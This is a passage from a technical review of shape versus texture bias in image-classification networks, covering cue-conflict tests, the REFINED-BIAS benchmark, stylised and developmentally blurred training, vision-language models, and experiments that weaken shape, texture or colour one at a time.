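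Some of the gap between people and networks may therefore come from differences in what each can recognise, and preference may matter less than the original figures suggest. Recognition is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people who can name 42% of the textures could have given many more texture answers than they did in the original experiment. However, the two studies used different procedures.

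The networks' advantage on texture may be due to style transfer, which matches textures as a VGG network computes them and so might make them clearer to a similar network than to a person. VGG-16 was the most texture-biased of the four networks, which fits this guess but doesn't prove it.

### A background full of texture

Style transfer covers the whole picture, so the elephant skin continues behind the cat, whereas a real cat's fur doesn't extend into the background. Burgert and colleagues point out that this gives texture an advantage in networks that add up local evidence over all positions, because the whole image provides evidence for "elephant" and only the part with the cat provides evidence for "cat".

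Tartaglini and colleagues tested this by fading the background to white. If $\alpha$ is the opacity of the white, a background pixel $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha \cdot \text{white}$$

They used six values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and did not change the object itself. They scored the networks by the similarity of internal values, as in their test with sets of three pictures.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet favoured shape in only 2% of comparisons with the original background, but in slightly more than half with a white background. Vision transformers, including CLIP, reached 70 to 80%, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels reached nearly 100%. Tartaglini and colleagues found a very similar pattern in the networks trained with labels when they used the networks' answers instead of internal values.

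In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 86 networks, this time with the accuracy-corrected score. Removing the background texture consistently and substantially raised the scores. The increase for ordinary networks was about as large as the one that training on stylised images produces on the original test.

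Doshi and colleagues conclude that the score depends on surrounding texture as well as on how a network represents shape, since the object's shape was the same in both versions. They are right about the score, but a white background also makes the outline much easier to see. The change therefore strengthens shape while weakening texture, and the experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

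Evidence suggests that networks can favour texture over shape even when the background is blank. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and placed them on white. People still favoured shape, and networks still favoured texture, though less than before. Nicholas Baker and colleagues had also filled silhouettes with texture in an earlier experiment, and found that texture dominated.

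The filled silhouettes differ from the masked images in what lies inside the outline. Style transfer leaves traces of the cat's eyes and nose, and masking the background doesn't remove them. Filling a blank silhouette does, and Tartaglini and colleagues note that this can also add recognisable parts of another object. A network that uses eyes and noses would therefore look shape-biased on the masked images and texture-biased on the filled silhouettes.

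Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, defends the texture result with a much simpler experiment. In the 28-by-28-pixel training images, every square was striped and every circle dotted, so a network could learn the task from either shape or texture. The test images swapped the surfaces and put texture only on the object, against a neutral background. The networks classified these images by texture, and they also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam got the same result with textured versions of two standard sets of small images, handwritten digits and clothing.

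This is good evidence that a texture preference doesn't require a textured background, but weaker evidence about networks trained on ImageNet. The networks in this experiment made ten passes over 5,000 tiny pictures, with two classes and two perfectly reliable cues, and may have come to rely on whichever cue was quicker to learn. In the test with texture alone, texture also filled the entire image, which gave it the same advantage that critics of the original experiment object to.

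### Silhouettes on the answer buttons

The 16 icons that people clicked were silhouettes. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that a participant who noticed both a cat and elephant skin may have chosen the cat because the icons showed shapes. Burgert and colleagues make the same objection.

Geirhos and colleagues ran two further experiments, each with ten new participants. Participants told to ignore texture and click on the shape gave almost the same answers as people given neutral instructions. Those told to ignore shape and click on the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. The researchers concluded that people use shape by default and find it very hard to ignore.

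The second control is less conclusive than it looks. An elephant icon shows the animal's outline even when the task is to identify its skin, so the buttons may have interfered with the texture answers that the instructions asked for. The textures were also hard to identify (accuracy was 42% in the later study), so people may have answered by shape when they couldn't recognize the texture.

A direct test would repeat the experiment with words on the buttons. Burgert and colleagues used written class names in their study, but they removed cues one at a time and didn't use images whose shape and texture conflicted, so their results don't show how much the icons mattered. The icons would need a very large effect to produce the 95.9% figure on their own. More plausibly, the icons exaggerated a real preference for shape.

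### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, to address most of these objections at once. Each image contains only shape or only texture.

They define texture as a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of various sizes, and shape as geometric structure that doesn't repeat, either an object's silhouette or a distinctive part. For example, an iPod and a comic book are both rectangles but have different parts. Honeycomb could be seen as either shape or texture, but it counts as texture under this definition because its pattern repeats.

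The test has 6,000 images, 300 in each of 20 classes derived from ImageNet. Ten classes are "shape-dominant", such as clock and hourglass, and ten are "texture-dominant", such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. A program makes a shape image by isolating the object, blurring its interior and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. It makes a texture image by cutting patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearranging them, so the outline never appears.

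The scoring uses all of a network's classes. If the correct class has rank $r_i$ in the network's ordering for image $i$, then sensitivity to a cue is the average of the reciprocal ranks over the $N$ images for that cue:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the correct class comes first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. A ratio then gives the preference:

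$$\text{texture preference} = \frac{\text{texture sensitivity}}{\text{shape sensitivity} + \text{texture sensitivity}}$$

People found these images much clearer than the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues measured agreement between participants with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the cue-conflict images. Accuracy was 99% for shape and 87% for texture. The comparison somewhat favors the new test, since naming one cue alone is easier than naming two that overlap.

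For a standard ResNet-50, texture preference falls from 0.77 on the cue-conflict images to 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS, where the network has no clear preference between shape and texture. (Kim and colleagues list sensitivities of 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, which give 0.50.)

The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when both are present. REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network does with each cue alone, so its result does not correct the cue-conflict result. A network could recognise contour drawings and texture patches equally well and still follow the texture whenever the two conflict. Kim and colleagues argue that their ratio still measures preference, and does so more precisely, but no image in their test makes a network choose between the cues.

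The separate sensitivities are more informative than the ratio. BagNets are a useful check because their design limits which shapes they can use. The BagNet with 9-pixel windows has a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72. With 33-pixel windows, the figures are 0.24 and 0.80. Shape sensitivity rises with window size, as expected, because larger windows can hold more contour.

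Kim and colleagues then tested 12 versions of ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. On the cue-conflict images, this training raised shape preference more than training aimed directly at shape did. On REFINED-BIAS, the adversarially trained networks' preference didn't differ significantly from the standard network's. In one of the most strongly trained versions, shape sensitivity was 0.43 and texture sensitivity 0.51, both lower than in the standard network. Adversarial training therefore changes which cue the network favours in a mixed image without making it better at recognising contours on their own.

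The ratio shows the same weakness when numerical precision is reduced. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of bits used to store each number in ResNets from 32 to 2. Accuracy fell, as did sensitivity to both cues on REFINED-BIAS, but the networks' shape preference on the cue-conflict images rose.

They also tested larger models by adding a linear classifier to networks already trained on very large datasets. These were three OpenCLIP models, openly available relatives of CLIP, and three DINOv2 models, which learned from images without labels. All six significantly preferred shape on REFINED-BIAS. On the cue-conflict images, all three DINOv2 models did, but only one OpenCLIP model. In both families, models more sensitive to shape and to texture were also more accurate on ImageNet.

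The two tests also differ on how shape preference relates to accuracy. On the cue-conflict images, ResNet-50s trained in different ways tend to be more accurate when they prefer texture more strongly, but among different architectures trained in the same way, the more accurate ones tend to prefer shape. On REFINED-BIAS, a preference for shape goes with higher accuracy in both comparisons.

### Comparing hourglasses with strawberries

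REFINED-BIAS measures shape on one set of classes and texture on another. It never tests whether a network can recognise a strawberry from its outline or an hourglass from its surface. A preference of 0.49 for texture therefore comes from comparing contour drawings of things with distinctive contours to patches of things with distinctive surfaces, and it depends on how difficult each set is.

Suppose two of the ten shape classes were replaced with harder ones, on which ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of only 0.1. If the other eight stayed at 0.563, average shape sensitivity would fall to 0.47 and texture preference would rise to about 0.55, even though the network had not changed. It is therefore safer to compare networks on the same 20 classes than to draw conclusions from where a single network falls relative to 0.5.

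Kim and colleagues defend the selection with a test on more ambiguous classes. Four kinds of training that they expected to favour shape all significantly increased shape preference on the 20 chosen classes, but none had a significant effect on the ambiguous ones. Adversarial training had a significant effect only on the ambiguous classes. They take these results as a reason to use only distinctive classes.

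A less favourable reading of the same numbers is that the findings hold for hourglasses and cheetahs but not for classes that people recognise by a mixture of cues. The argument is also partly circular, because the benchmark is judged reliable for matching expectations about what each kind of training does, and a benchmark should test those expectations. Nobody knew in advance, for example, that adversarial training leaves shape preference unchanged.

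Using the same classes for both cues would remove the dependence on class difficulty, but it would bring back the problem seen with bottles. An hourglass, for example, has very little surface pattern of its own, and a picture of many hourglasses used as a texture would still contain hourglass shapes.

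## What makes a network prefer shape, and whether it helps

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 22% on the cue-conflict images, but the same architecture reached 81% after training on different images. Texture bias therefore depends heavily on training, and researchers have since found several other ways to reduce it. Many hoped that shape-biased networks would also be more robust to noise, blur and adversarial images, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

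### Training on repainted photographs

The 81% comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who created Stylized-ImageNet by using style transfer to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline but may have brushstrokes in place of fur. Because the painting is unrelated to the animal, the surface texture no longer indicates the class. The cue-conflict images were made with a different style-transfer method, so a network couldn't score well on that test just by learning one method's artifacts.

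BagNets, which score small windows separately, give an idea of how much local evidence the repainting removes. The figures are top-5 accuracy.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

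An ordinary ResNet-50 got only 16.4% on the stylised images, while the one trained on stylised images got 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues take this as evidence that shape features generalise well. However, they started the stylised training from a network already trained on ImageNet, so some of the 82.6% may come from that earlier training.

Training on stylised images alone also reduced top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both stylised images and ordinary photographs, then fine-tuning on the photographs, brought accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the original level. Using this network as the base for an object detector raised the detector's score on the Pascal VOC test from 70.7 to 75.1. With the network trained only on stylised images, the detector scored 70.6, so a strong shape bias didn't improve detection by itself.

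### Crops, blur and colour

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the causes of texture bias and for ways to reduce it that are less drastic than stylisation.

One test of whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture used large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of little S's. The two letters come from the same alphabet and differ only in size, so neither is harder to learn in principle. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it faster. Nothing in these architectures forces a network to prefer texture, so the most likely causes of that preference are ImageNet and the usual way of training on it.

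Random cropping may be one reason networks favour texture over shape. In standard training, the network gets a random piece of each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area and enlarged to full size. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur and no outline. When Hermann and colleagues always cropped from the centre instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and also increased in three other architectures. Top-1 accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%, because the network lost the variety that random crops provide.

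They then added changes that resemble natural variation in lighting and focus. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet top-1 | Sketches top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
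| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + changes to 75% of images, up from 50% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The last two networks prefer shape even though they never trained on stylised images. The share of shape answers more than tripled, so worse texture recognition can't explain the whole rise. But accuracy on sketches, which should benefit most from attention to contours, stopped improving at a shape bias of 49%.

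A network's shape bias depends more on the images it learns from than on the task it learns. Hermann and colleagues compared ordinary labelled training with several objectives that need no labels. A ResNet-50 trained to detect whether a photograph was upside down or sideways had a shape bias of 32%, compared with 22% for labelled training. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar internal values to two altered copies of the same photograph, reached 37%. But labelled training with SimCLR's crops, blur and colour changes reached 40%, so the alterations probably caused most of SimCLR's advantage. Another objective, which also treats altered copies of one image as equivalent, lowered shape bias to 14%.

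Architecture also had a smaller effect. A ResNet-50 with every convolution replaced by local attention, the kind of operation that transformers use, had a shape bias of 20%, compared with 23% for the matching convolutional network.

### Shape information that goes unused

A network may compute shape even if its answers don't reflect it. Hermann and colleagues froze two ordinary networks and trained linear classifiers on their internal values to identify either the shape or the texture of a mixed image. Using the output of AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers identified shape 78% of the time and texture 66%. Using ResNet-50's last layer before it averages over positions, they identified shape 66% of the time and texture 81%. Guessing would give about 6%. Shape accuracy fell in the later layers of both networks, so both lost shape information before producing their answers.

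Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, reached a similar conclusion by retraining an ordinary 18-layer ResNet on stylised images, adjusting only the scale and offset of its normalisation layers. These settings strengthen or weaken existing features but don't create new filters. The number of images the network classified by shape still doubled, from 63 to 130 out of 400 mixed images. The network had already learned features that respond to shape, but they had little influence on its answers.

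This is evidence against interpreting a low shape bias as an inability to detect shape. It also helps explain why fairly modest changes in training can shift a network's preference so much.

### Very large models and image generators

Two results from 2023 approached or exceeded the human shape bias of 96%. Dehghani and colleagues reported 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Jaini and colleagues reported 99% for a classifier built from Imagen, which generates images from text. To classify an image, they added noise to it, used Imagen to remove the noise, guided by each of several descriptions in turn, and chose the description that gave the best reconstruction.

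These figures are historical, and neither result isolates a cause. A generator has to position every part of a picture correctly, which may be why it favours shape. But Imagen also differs from an ordinary classifier in size, training data and use of language.

More data alone is not enough to make a network prefer shape. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested a ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional images. It was more accurate than the standard version on most tests, but both had a shape bias of 21%.

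### Adding language

Many vision-language models connect an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a large language model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a wide range of these models on the cue-conflict images. In one version of the test, the model picked one of 16 lettered options. In the other, it wrote a short caption, which a separate program matched to the nearest class.

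The models' shape bias ranged from 53% to 74% when they chose from lettered options. When they wrote captions, it ranged from 54% to 73%, apart from outliers as low as 38%. These figures are far above the 22% of an ordinary ResNet-50 and far below those of people. Most are also slightly above the roughly 60% of CLIP's large vision transformer, which many of the models use as their encoder.

Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that combining vision with language changes how a model uses visual cues and tends to shift it towards shape. Their comparison of 11 models with the exact encoder inside each supports the claim of a change better than the claim of a shift towards shape. Two models had a significantly higher shape bias than their encoder, two had a significantly lower one, and the other seven didn't differ significantly. The largest rise was 7.4 points and the largest fall was 9.5. Most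 of the preference for shape was already in the encoder. However, the encoders had learned from captions, so the comparison can't rule out an earlier effect of language.

The wording of the question also affects shape bias. The researchers wrote prompts such as "Identify the primary shape in the image", and had another language model write more and refine them using the resulting scores. Changing the prompt alone pushed shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Steering towards texture often worked better than steering towards shape. A vision-language model's measured shape bias therefore depends on the question as well as the model. The models in this study, such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are several generations old.

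In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried using language only to guide training. A class label identifies a picture as a cat but doesn't show that cats are more like dogs than like trucks. Written descriptions of the classes contain this information, and a pretrained language model can turn them into lists of numbers that reflect it.

Their explicit method adds a penalty to ordinary training. For a batch of $N$ images, let $S_v$ be the table of similarities between the vision network's internal values for each pair of images, and $S_l$ the table of similarities between the matching class descriptions. The penalty is

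$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l \rVert^2$$

The penalty shrinks as the two tables become more alike, so the network learns to treat a photograph of a cat as closer to one of a dog than to one of a truck. The finished network doesn't need the language model. The implicit method replaces the penalty with a frozen piece of a language model, placed between the vision network and its final classifier.

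On mixed images made from a small version of ImageNet, both methods shifted answers from texture towards shape. It isn't clear that the meaning of the descriptions caused the shift. Gowda and colleagues checked this on other tasks by shuffling the descriptions so that classes got the wrong ones. On a set of face photographs with a misleading link between hair colour and gender, correct descriptions raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.1%, but shuffled ones also raised it, to 68.9%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, shuffled descriptions reduced accuracy. Without the same check on mixed images, we can't rule out that the penalty favours shape for reasons unrelated to language.

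### The developmental visual diet

Newborns have blurry vision with poor contrast and little colour, and all three improve over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that imitate this development. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and fitted a smooth curve to each ability. Each pass through the training images corresponds to a fixed number of months of life, and three changes to the images make them match vision at that age.

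1. **Blur.** For an image $w$ pixels wide and a visual acuity of $x$, the width of the blur is

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100 \cdot x}$$

A newborn-like acuity of 20/600 corresponds to blurring a 224-pixel image with a $\sigma$ of about 9 pixels. At the normal adult acuity of 20/20, $\sigma$ is 0.3 pixels.

2. **Contrast.** A Fourier transform splits the image into waves, from broad to fine, each with its own strength. The program deletes all waves weaker than a threshold and rebuilds the image from the rest. At age $t$ in months, the threshold is

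$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(|t/\lambda|,\,1)}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest wave, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are settings. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.0001, $\lambda$ is 100 and $C_t$ starts at 0. At birth, the program deletes everything weaker than one ten-thousandth of the strongest wave. If $C_t$ has reached 0.9 by 200 months, the threshold has fallen to 5% of that.

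3. **Colour.** The program mixes a greyscale copy with the original, $I_t = (1-S_t)\,I_{\text{gray}} + S_t\,I_{\text{RGB}}$, and colour sensitivity $S_t$ rises from 0 to 1 with age.

All tests used sharp, full-colour images. On ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday classes, a normally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A version that aged four months per pass reached a shape bias of 70%, and its accuracy rose to 65.0%. At two months per pass, shape bias was 83% and accuracy dropped by 4.3 points. The slowest version, which aged one month per pass and so spent the longest time with poor vision, reached a shape bias of 90% on ecoset and 94% on a smaller collection.

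Lu and colleagues describe this as the strongest reliance on shape so far, but Imagen's 99% is higher and their comparison left out generative classifiers. They also report the median over the 16 shape classes, so their figures aren't exactly comparable with those from other studies. The result is still impressive for a 50-layer network trained with a simple change to its images.

Surprisingly, the change in contrast raised shape bias more than blur did, although earlier studies of this kind had concentrated on blur. Blur alone raised shape bias from 34% to 41%, contrast alone raised it to 73%, and all three changes together raised it to 85%. According to Lu and colleagues, the strong waves carry an object's broad structure and the weak ones mostly carry texture. If so, the contrast step would remove texture from the training images, as stylisation does, but without using paintings. Networks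 that received the same changes in random order gave fewer shape answers than those that received them in order from birth to adulthood.

The networks also became more robust. At the highest severity of image corruption, the two-months-per-pass version was about twice as accurate as the normal network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under damage such as heavy JPEG compression. Under a standard adversarial attack called projected gradient descent, it was 39% accurate, compared with 11% for the normal network.

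The strongest of these adversarial attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. When Lu and colleagues trained comparison networks to resist attacks, they used changes up to 16 times larger. The attacks they call black-box add random noise without searching for the network's weak points. The diet clearly helps against very small perturbations, but these tests don't show how well it would protect against a determined attacker.

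### Whether shape bias brings robustness

Relying on shape might protect a network from distortion, because snow or sensor noise can ruin the look of a cat's fur while leaving its outline intact. Geirhos and colleagues made this argument for Stylized-ImageNet, and the network trained on it beat the ordinary one on almost every distortion they tried, including noise and reduced contrast, but not on blur.

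Results were more mixed on ImageNet-C, a broader benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs and combines the errors into one score, where lower is better. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.7. The network trained only on stylised images, with its shape bias of 81%, did slightly worse at 77.3. It was better on noise but much worse on changes in brightness and on JPEG compression. Training on stylised and ordinary images together lowered the score to 69.3.

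Stylisation makes texture useless, but it also gives the network far more varied images. Mummadi and colleagues separated these two effects by training 18-layer ResNets on different versions of images from 20 ImageNet classes. Edge maps, which are white contours on black, emphasise shape without adding variety of style. They also stylised the edge maps, and in one training set they blended the stylised edges with the original photographs. All the networks except the ordinary one later trained on ordinary photographs too, and all reached about 87% accuracy on clean images.

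They counted shape and texture answers on 100 mixed images. The shape-bias column below applies the usual ratio to their counts.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
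| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edges blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps made the network much more shape-biased but slightly less robust. Training on the blended images gave the best robustness and the lowest shape bias of any treatment. All four robust networks were trained with stylised images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

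Their ranking of the networks depends on how they measure shape bias. They count shape answers, which puts edge maps ahead of stylised photographs, 46 to 34. The ratio reverses this order, because the network trained on stylised photographs gave almost no texture answers. By the ratio, training on stylised photographs no longer appears to produce less shape bias but more robustness than training on edge maps. The conclusion still holds, because edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75% without improving robustness. The researchers found the same pattern with 200 classes and with three other architectures.

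Edge maps are an imperfect control because they look very different from photographs, and a network may learn contour detectors from them that work poorly on noisy images. So the experiment is good evidence that a higher shape bias isn't enough for robustness, but weaker evidence that it never contributes.

### What a comparison across networks can show

Another approach is to collect many existing networks and check whether the more shape-biased ones are also more robust. This is cheap and covers more kinds of training than any single experiment, but it is easy to misread. Here are four imaginary networks:

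| Network | Training | Shape bias | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| B | Ordinary | 30% | 15% |
| C | Adversarial | 50% | 60% |
| D | Adversarial | 60% | 55% |

Across all four networks, shape bias and robustness tend to rise together, with a Spearman correlation (which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1) of 0.6. But within each kind of training, the more shape-biased network is less robust. Adversarial training raised both shape bias and robustness, and increasing shape bias in some other way would not bring the expected gain in robustness.

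Differences in architecture can mislead in the same way, so Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 networks that all use the ResNet-50 architecture and differ only in training. The training methods included stylised training, adversarial training and a range of augmentation methods. Gavrikov and Keuper tested every network with the same software, because small differences in how programs load images can distort the comparison.

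As in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, more shape-biased ResNet-50s were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On other tests, the pattern depended on the kind of training. Among networks that weren't adversarially trained, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on drawings, artistic renditions and stylised images, which makes sense because such pictures lack the usual textures. Shape bias didn't correlate with performance on the other tests, including robustness to corruption.

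Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy on drawings and under adversarial attack was highest at a shape bias of about 50% and lower on either side. A rank correlation can be near zero for a curve like this, so a near-zero value doesn't prove that two things are unrelated.

Two of the 48 networks had almost the same shape bias, 13% and 17%, but their accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult natural photographs, differed by 10.4 points. Something other than shape bias must account for most of that gap.

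Even when models share an architecture, their training methods differ in many ways, including the images, the objective and the length of training. Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that their collection can neither prove nor rule out a causal effect. Testing for one requires changing shape bias while holding the rest constant, which is difficult because researchers can't adjust shape bias directly.

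The developmental diet results are ambiguous in the same way, because the contrast step was the main source of both shape bias and robustness. One could have caused the other, or the altered images could have caused both. The blur step is more informative because it barely raised shape bias by itself, yet still made networks more robust to motion blur and poor focus. Training on blurred images explains that more simply than a preference for shape does.

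## Removing shape, texture or colour one at a time

Cue-conflict images show which cue a network follows when two of them disagree, but not how many ordinary photographs it would get wrong without one of those cues. Burgert and colleagues measured this by weakening shape, texture and colour in turn and recording the remaining accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they weakened texture, but only 28% when they weakened shape by cutting each image into 36 squares and shuffling them. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not biased towards texture. However, shuffling squares that small also damages texture, which makes the conclusion less secure.

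### Preference and reliance can differ

The imaginary cat-and-elephant network followed texture when it conflicted with shape, yet it still recognised the cat from its outline alone. *The Shape of Events* shows that real networks can also prefer one cue in a conflict and still rely on another. The most shape-biased of its nine 34-layer ResNets was an adversarially trained one, with a shape bias of 57%, compared with 21% for the ordinary version. It also depended more on colour. Converting the test photographs to greyscale cut its accuracy by a quarter, from 66.0% to 49.5%, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell by about a sixth, from 73.9% to 62.4%.

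Two networks with similar shape bias also responded differently when researchers disrupted shape by shuffling pieces of the test images. One had learned partly by imitating a network trained on recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness and so picks up edges more reliably than surfaces. Its shape bias was 38%, compared with 43% for the other, which was trained on both stylised and ordinary photographs. Shuffling reduced accuracy more steeply in the event-camera network than in an ordinary network, but it affected the network trained on stylised images about as much as the ordinary one.

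### How Burgert and colleagues weakened each cue

They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday classes such as cat, car and airplane. Most were photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so the set is easier than ImageNet as a whole. Each photograph also had four altered versions:

- **Global shape:** they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
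- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
- **Texture:** they smoothed the image with a bilateral filter.
- **Colour:** they converted the image to greyscale.

A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In its standard form, the new value of pixel $p$ is

$$x'_p = \frac{\sum_q w_{pq}\,x_q}{\sum_q w_{pq}}, \qquad w_{pq} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2}{2\sigma_s^2} - \frac{\lVert x_p-x_q\rVert^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

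where $q$ runs over the nearby pixels, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with difference in colour. Neighbouring hairs in a cat's fur have similar colours, so the filter blends them together. A pixel on the other side of the cat's outline usually has a different colour and counts for less, so the outline stays fairly sharp. An ordinary Gaussian blur has only the distance term and softens both.

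To check that each manipulation weakened the intended cue, Burgert and colleagues computed a texture score and a shape score, where 1 means no change from the original. The texture score averages two measures of fine detail, the variation in brightness within 11-pixel-wide windows and the share of the image's energy in high frequencies. The shape score compares edges and brightness gradients with those at the same positions in the original.

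| Manipulation | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 6-by-6 shuffle | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotating each square of a 6-by-6 grid in place | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The bilateral filter left about half of the measured texture, while the shuffle left less than a fifth of the measured shape, so a network that relied equally on shape and texture would probably perform worse after the shuffle than after the filter. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their manipulations reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that shape, texture and colour overlap too much to be isolated perfectly.

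Twenty people took the same test. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for the same short time as in the cue-conflict experiment, and then chose from 16 written class names or clicked "not clear". Burgert and colleagues note that short exposures and a fixed list of categories may not reflect how people see in everyday life.

### How much accuracy was left

The table gives retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and the "modern" ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but had longer and more varied training.

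| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The 6-by-6 shuffle reduced performance the most in every row, including the one for people. For the standard ResNet-50, weakening texture reduced performance slightly more than the coarse shuffle did.

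Better training more than doubled how much performance the same architecture kept under the fine shuffle, so the 28% is not a fixed property of convolutional networks. This doesn't necessarily mean the modern network relies less on shape, because its training included pasting a rectangle from one photograph into another and blanking out random rectangles, which may have taught it to cope with rectangular seams. Burgert and colleagues list this kind of similarity between training changes and test changes as a limitation. Modern training didn't help every architecture, since EfficientNet kept 24% and MobileNetV3 22%.

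CLIP came closest to people overall, and Burgert and colleagues suggest this is because it learned from captions. That is possible, but DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet without captions, kept 73% under the fine shuffle. A model can therefore achieve most of CLIP's lead over the standard ResNet-50 without captions.

Some of the gap between people and networks comes from the 0.5 probability threshold for networks' answers. When the top-scoring class was taken as the answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% under the fine shuffle, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, almost the same as people. The order of the cues didn't change.

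The number of classes matters more. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average retained accuracy was 62% with weakened texture and 24% under the fine shuffle. The loss from weakening texture was therefore nearly twice as large as with 16 classes and easier photographs. That makes sense, because telling a cat from a car takes less surface detail than telling two breeds of retriever apart. The shuffle still reduced accuracy more than weakening texture did in 88% of the classes.

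They also removed two cues at once, using ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and then adapted to several sets of everyday photographs. Filtering plus greyscale was meant to leave only shape, shuffling plus greyscale only texture, and shuffling plus filtering only colour. Accuracy was highest with shape, lower with texture and close to guessing with colour. This fits their conclusion but doesn't independently support it, because the filtered images still contained about half of the measured texture.

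### What a 6-by-6 shuffle breaks

A 6-by-6 grid cuts a 224-pixel image into pieces about 37 pixels wide. This breaks up longer contours, but also any texture that needs a larger area to be recognisable.

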